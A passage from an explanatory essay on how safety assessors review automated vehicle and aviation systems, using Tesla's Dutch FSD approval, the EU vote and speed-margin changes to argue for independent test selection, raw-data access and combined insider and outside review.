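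In Europe, manufacturers must pay for these reviews. Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months' work, which came to only about €9 for each Dutch car using the system by June. A week after the dispute, an employee of the RDW, the Dutch regulator, invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort". The emails, described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), also show that the RDW offered to watch some tests remotely and that an employee did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" on software updates. The RDW calls such contact routine and says that it doesn't compromise its independence. The emails don't prove that the RDW approved an unsafe system, but they show that Tesla bargained over how closely the authority would look.

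Approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software across the EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The committee's meeting has moved from 1 to 15 December (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval by 2 December (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Germany had not, although its transport minister supports fast approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). A letter from the European Commission indicates that everyone involved still wants technical changes first. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

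The need for other countries' votes has already changed the car. The first approved version could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, and in November the RDW approved a cut to 10 per cent at Tesla's request (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the car's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With the brakes assumed for the van on a dry road, its stopping distance from that speed falls from about 54 m to about 31 m. Tesla has also agreed to earlier attention warnings and to hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Countries that could still vote no seem to have obtained more than the RDW, which had already approved the car.

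### What an assessor needs to see

The MAX, the Pentagon office and the Tesla review each point to something assessors need. They need a list of every change since the last review, with the old and new limits side by side, so that they don't judge a version that no longer exists, as the FAA's training officials did with MCAS. They also need direct access to raw test data, including data from failed runs and abandoned versions. Finally, they need to be able to question engineers without their managers in the room and to choose some of the tests.

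Who chooses the records an assessor checks matters more than how many are checked. If 5 per cent of the van's test records contain a serious error, an assessor who picks 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer picks the 60, the assessor may find none, however carefully they read.

An assessor of a learned component needs to run the network on new inputs more than they need its weights, which nobody can interpret just by reading. A company could allow these tests on its own premises without revealing its design, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason to limit what an assessor sees. It is a slightly better reason to withhold a file from the public, but an authority could still publish its test method, the number of runs and the number of failures without letting a competitor copy the software.

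### Independence, expertise and speed

Defenders of delegation argue, correctly, that independent reviewers are of little use if they lack expertise. An official who doesn't understand a flight-control system has to rely on the manufacturer's explanation of it, and the Pentagon's overstretched testers are now in a similar position. Insiders also work faster, and delays can lead to deaths.

The arrangements work better together. Suppose an insider notices 80 per cent of the serious faults in a design but feels free to report only half of those, or 40 per cent of the total. An outsider notices 50 per cent and reports them all. If their reports are statistically independent, together they cover 70 per cent of the faults.

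Using both company staff and outside reviewers need not take much longer if the outsiders start early and focus on what is new. For the van, the company's staff could check the brakes and wiring while an outside team examined the pedestrian detector and the assumptions about low sun. The manufacturer could still pay, as in Europe, but the authority should choose the team and fix the fee before work begins, so that the company can't bargain over either when the team asks difficult questions.
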